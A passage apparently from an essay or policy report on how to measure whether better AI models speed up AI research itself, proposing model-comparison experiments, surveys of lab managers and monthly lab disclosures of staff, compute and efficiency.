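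The experiment with better and worse models would address the central weakness of existing uplift studies, most of which compare people who use AI with people who don't. That comparison measures the total benefit of AI so far, but the feedback condition depends on the extra benefit from improving a model. If researchers are three times as productive with either of two models as they are without AI, then AI is very useful, but the better model adds nothing to the feedback loop.

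Some of the missing information would be easy to collect. A laboratory could ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would barely help but doubling both would help a lot, experiments are probably a bottleneck. The managers' guesses would be less reliable than an experiment that randomly assigned staff and chips, but several laboratories could provide them within weeks.

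Even without an experiment, timing would help to separate feedback from the other causes. If laboratories published monthly figures for staff, computing power, AI use and efficiency on a fixed set of training problems, an auditor could check whether efficiency rises after researchers get a better model, and whether it rises more in teams that use the model heavily. Feedback is a less likely explanation if every team speeds up together when the laboratory adopts a new training method. It is more likely if heavy users speed up first and their lead grows with each better model, although this could also happen because good teams adopt new tools first.

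McCandlish's concern about helping competitors is reasonable when the evidence describes a particular discovery. It applies much less to the share of a budget spent on running AI researchers or to the yearly growth of research staff. Cunningham and colleagues chose their requests partly because laboratories could feasibly publish the answers.
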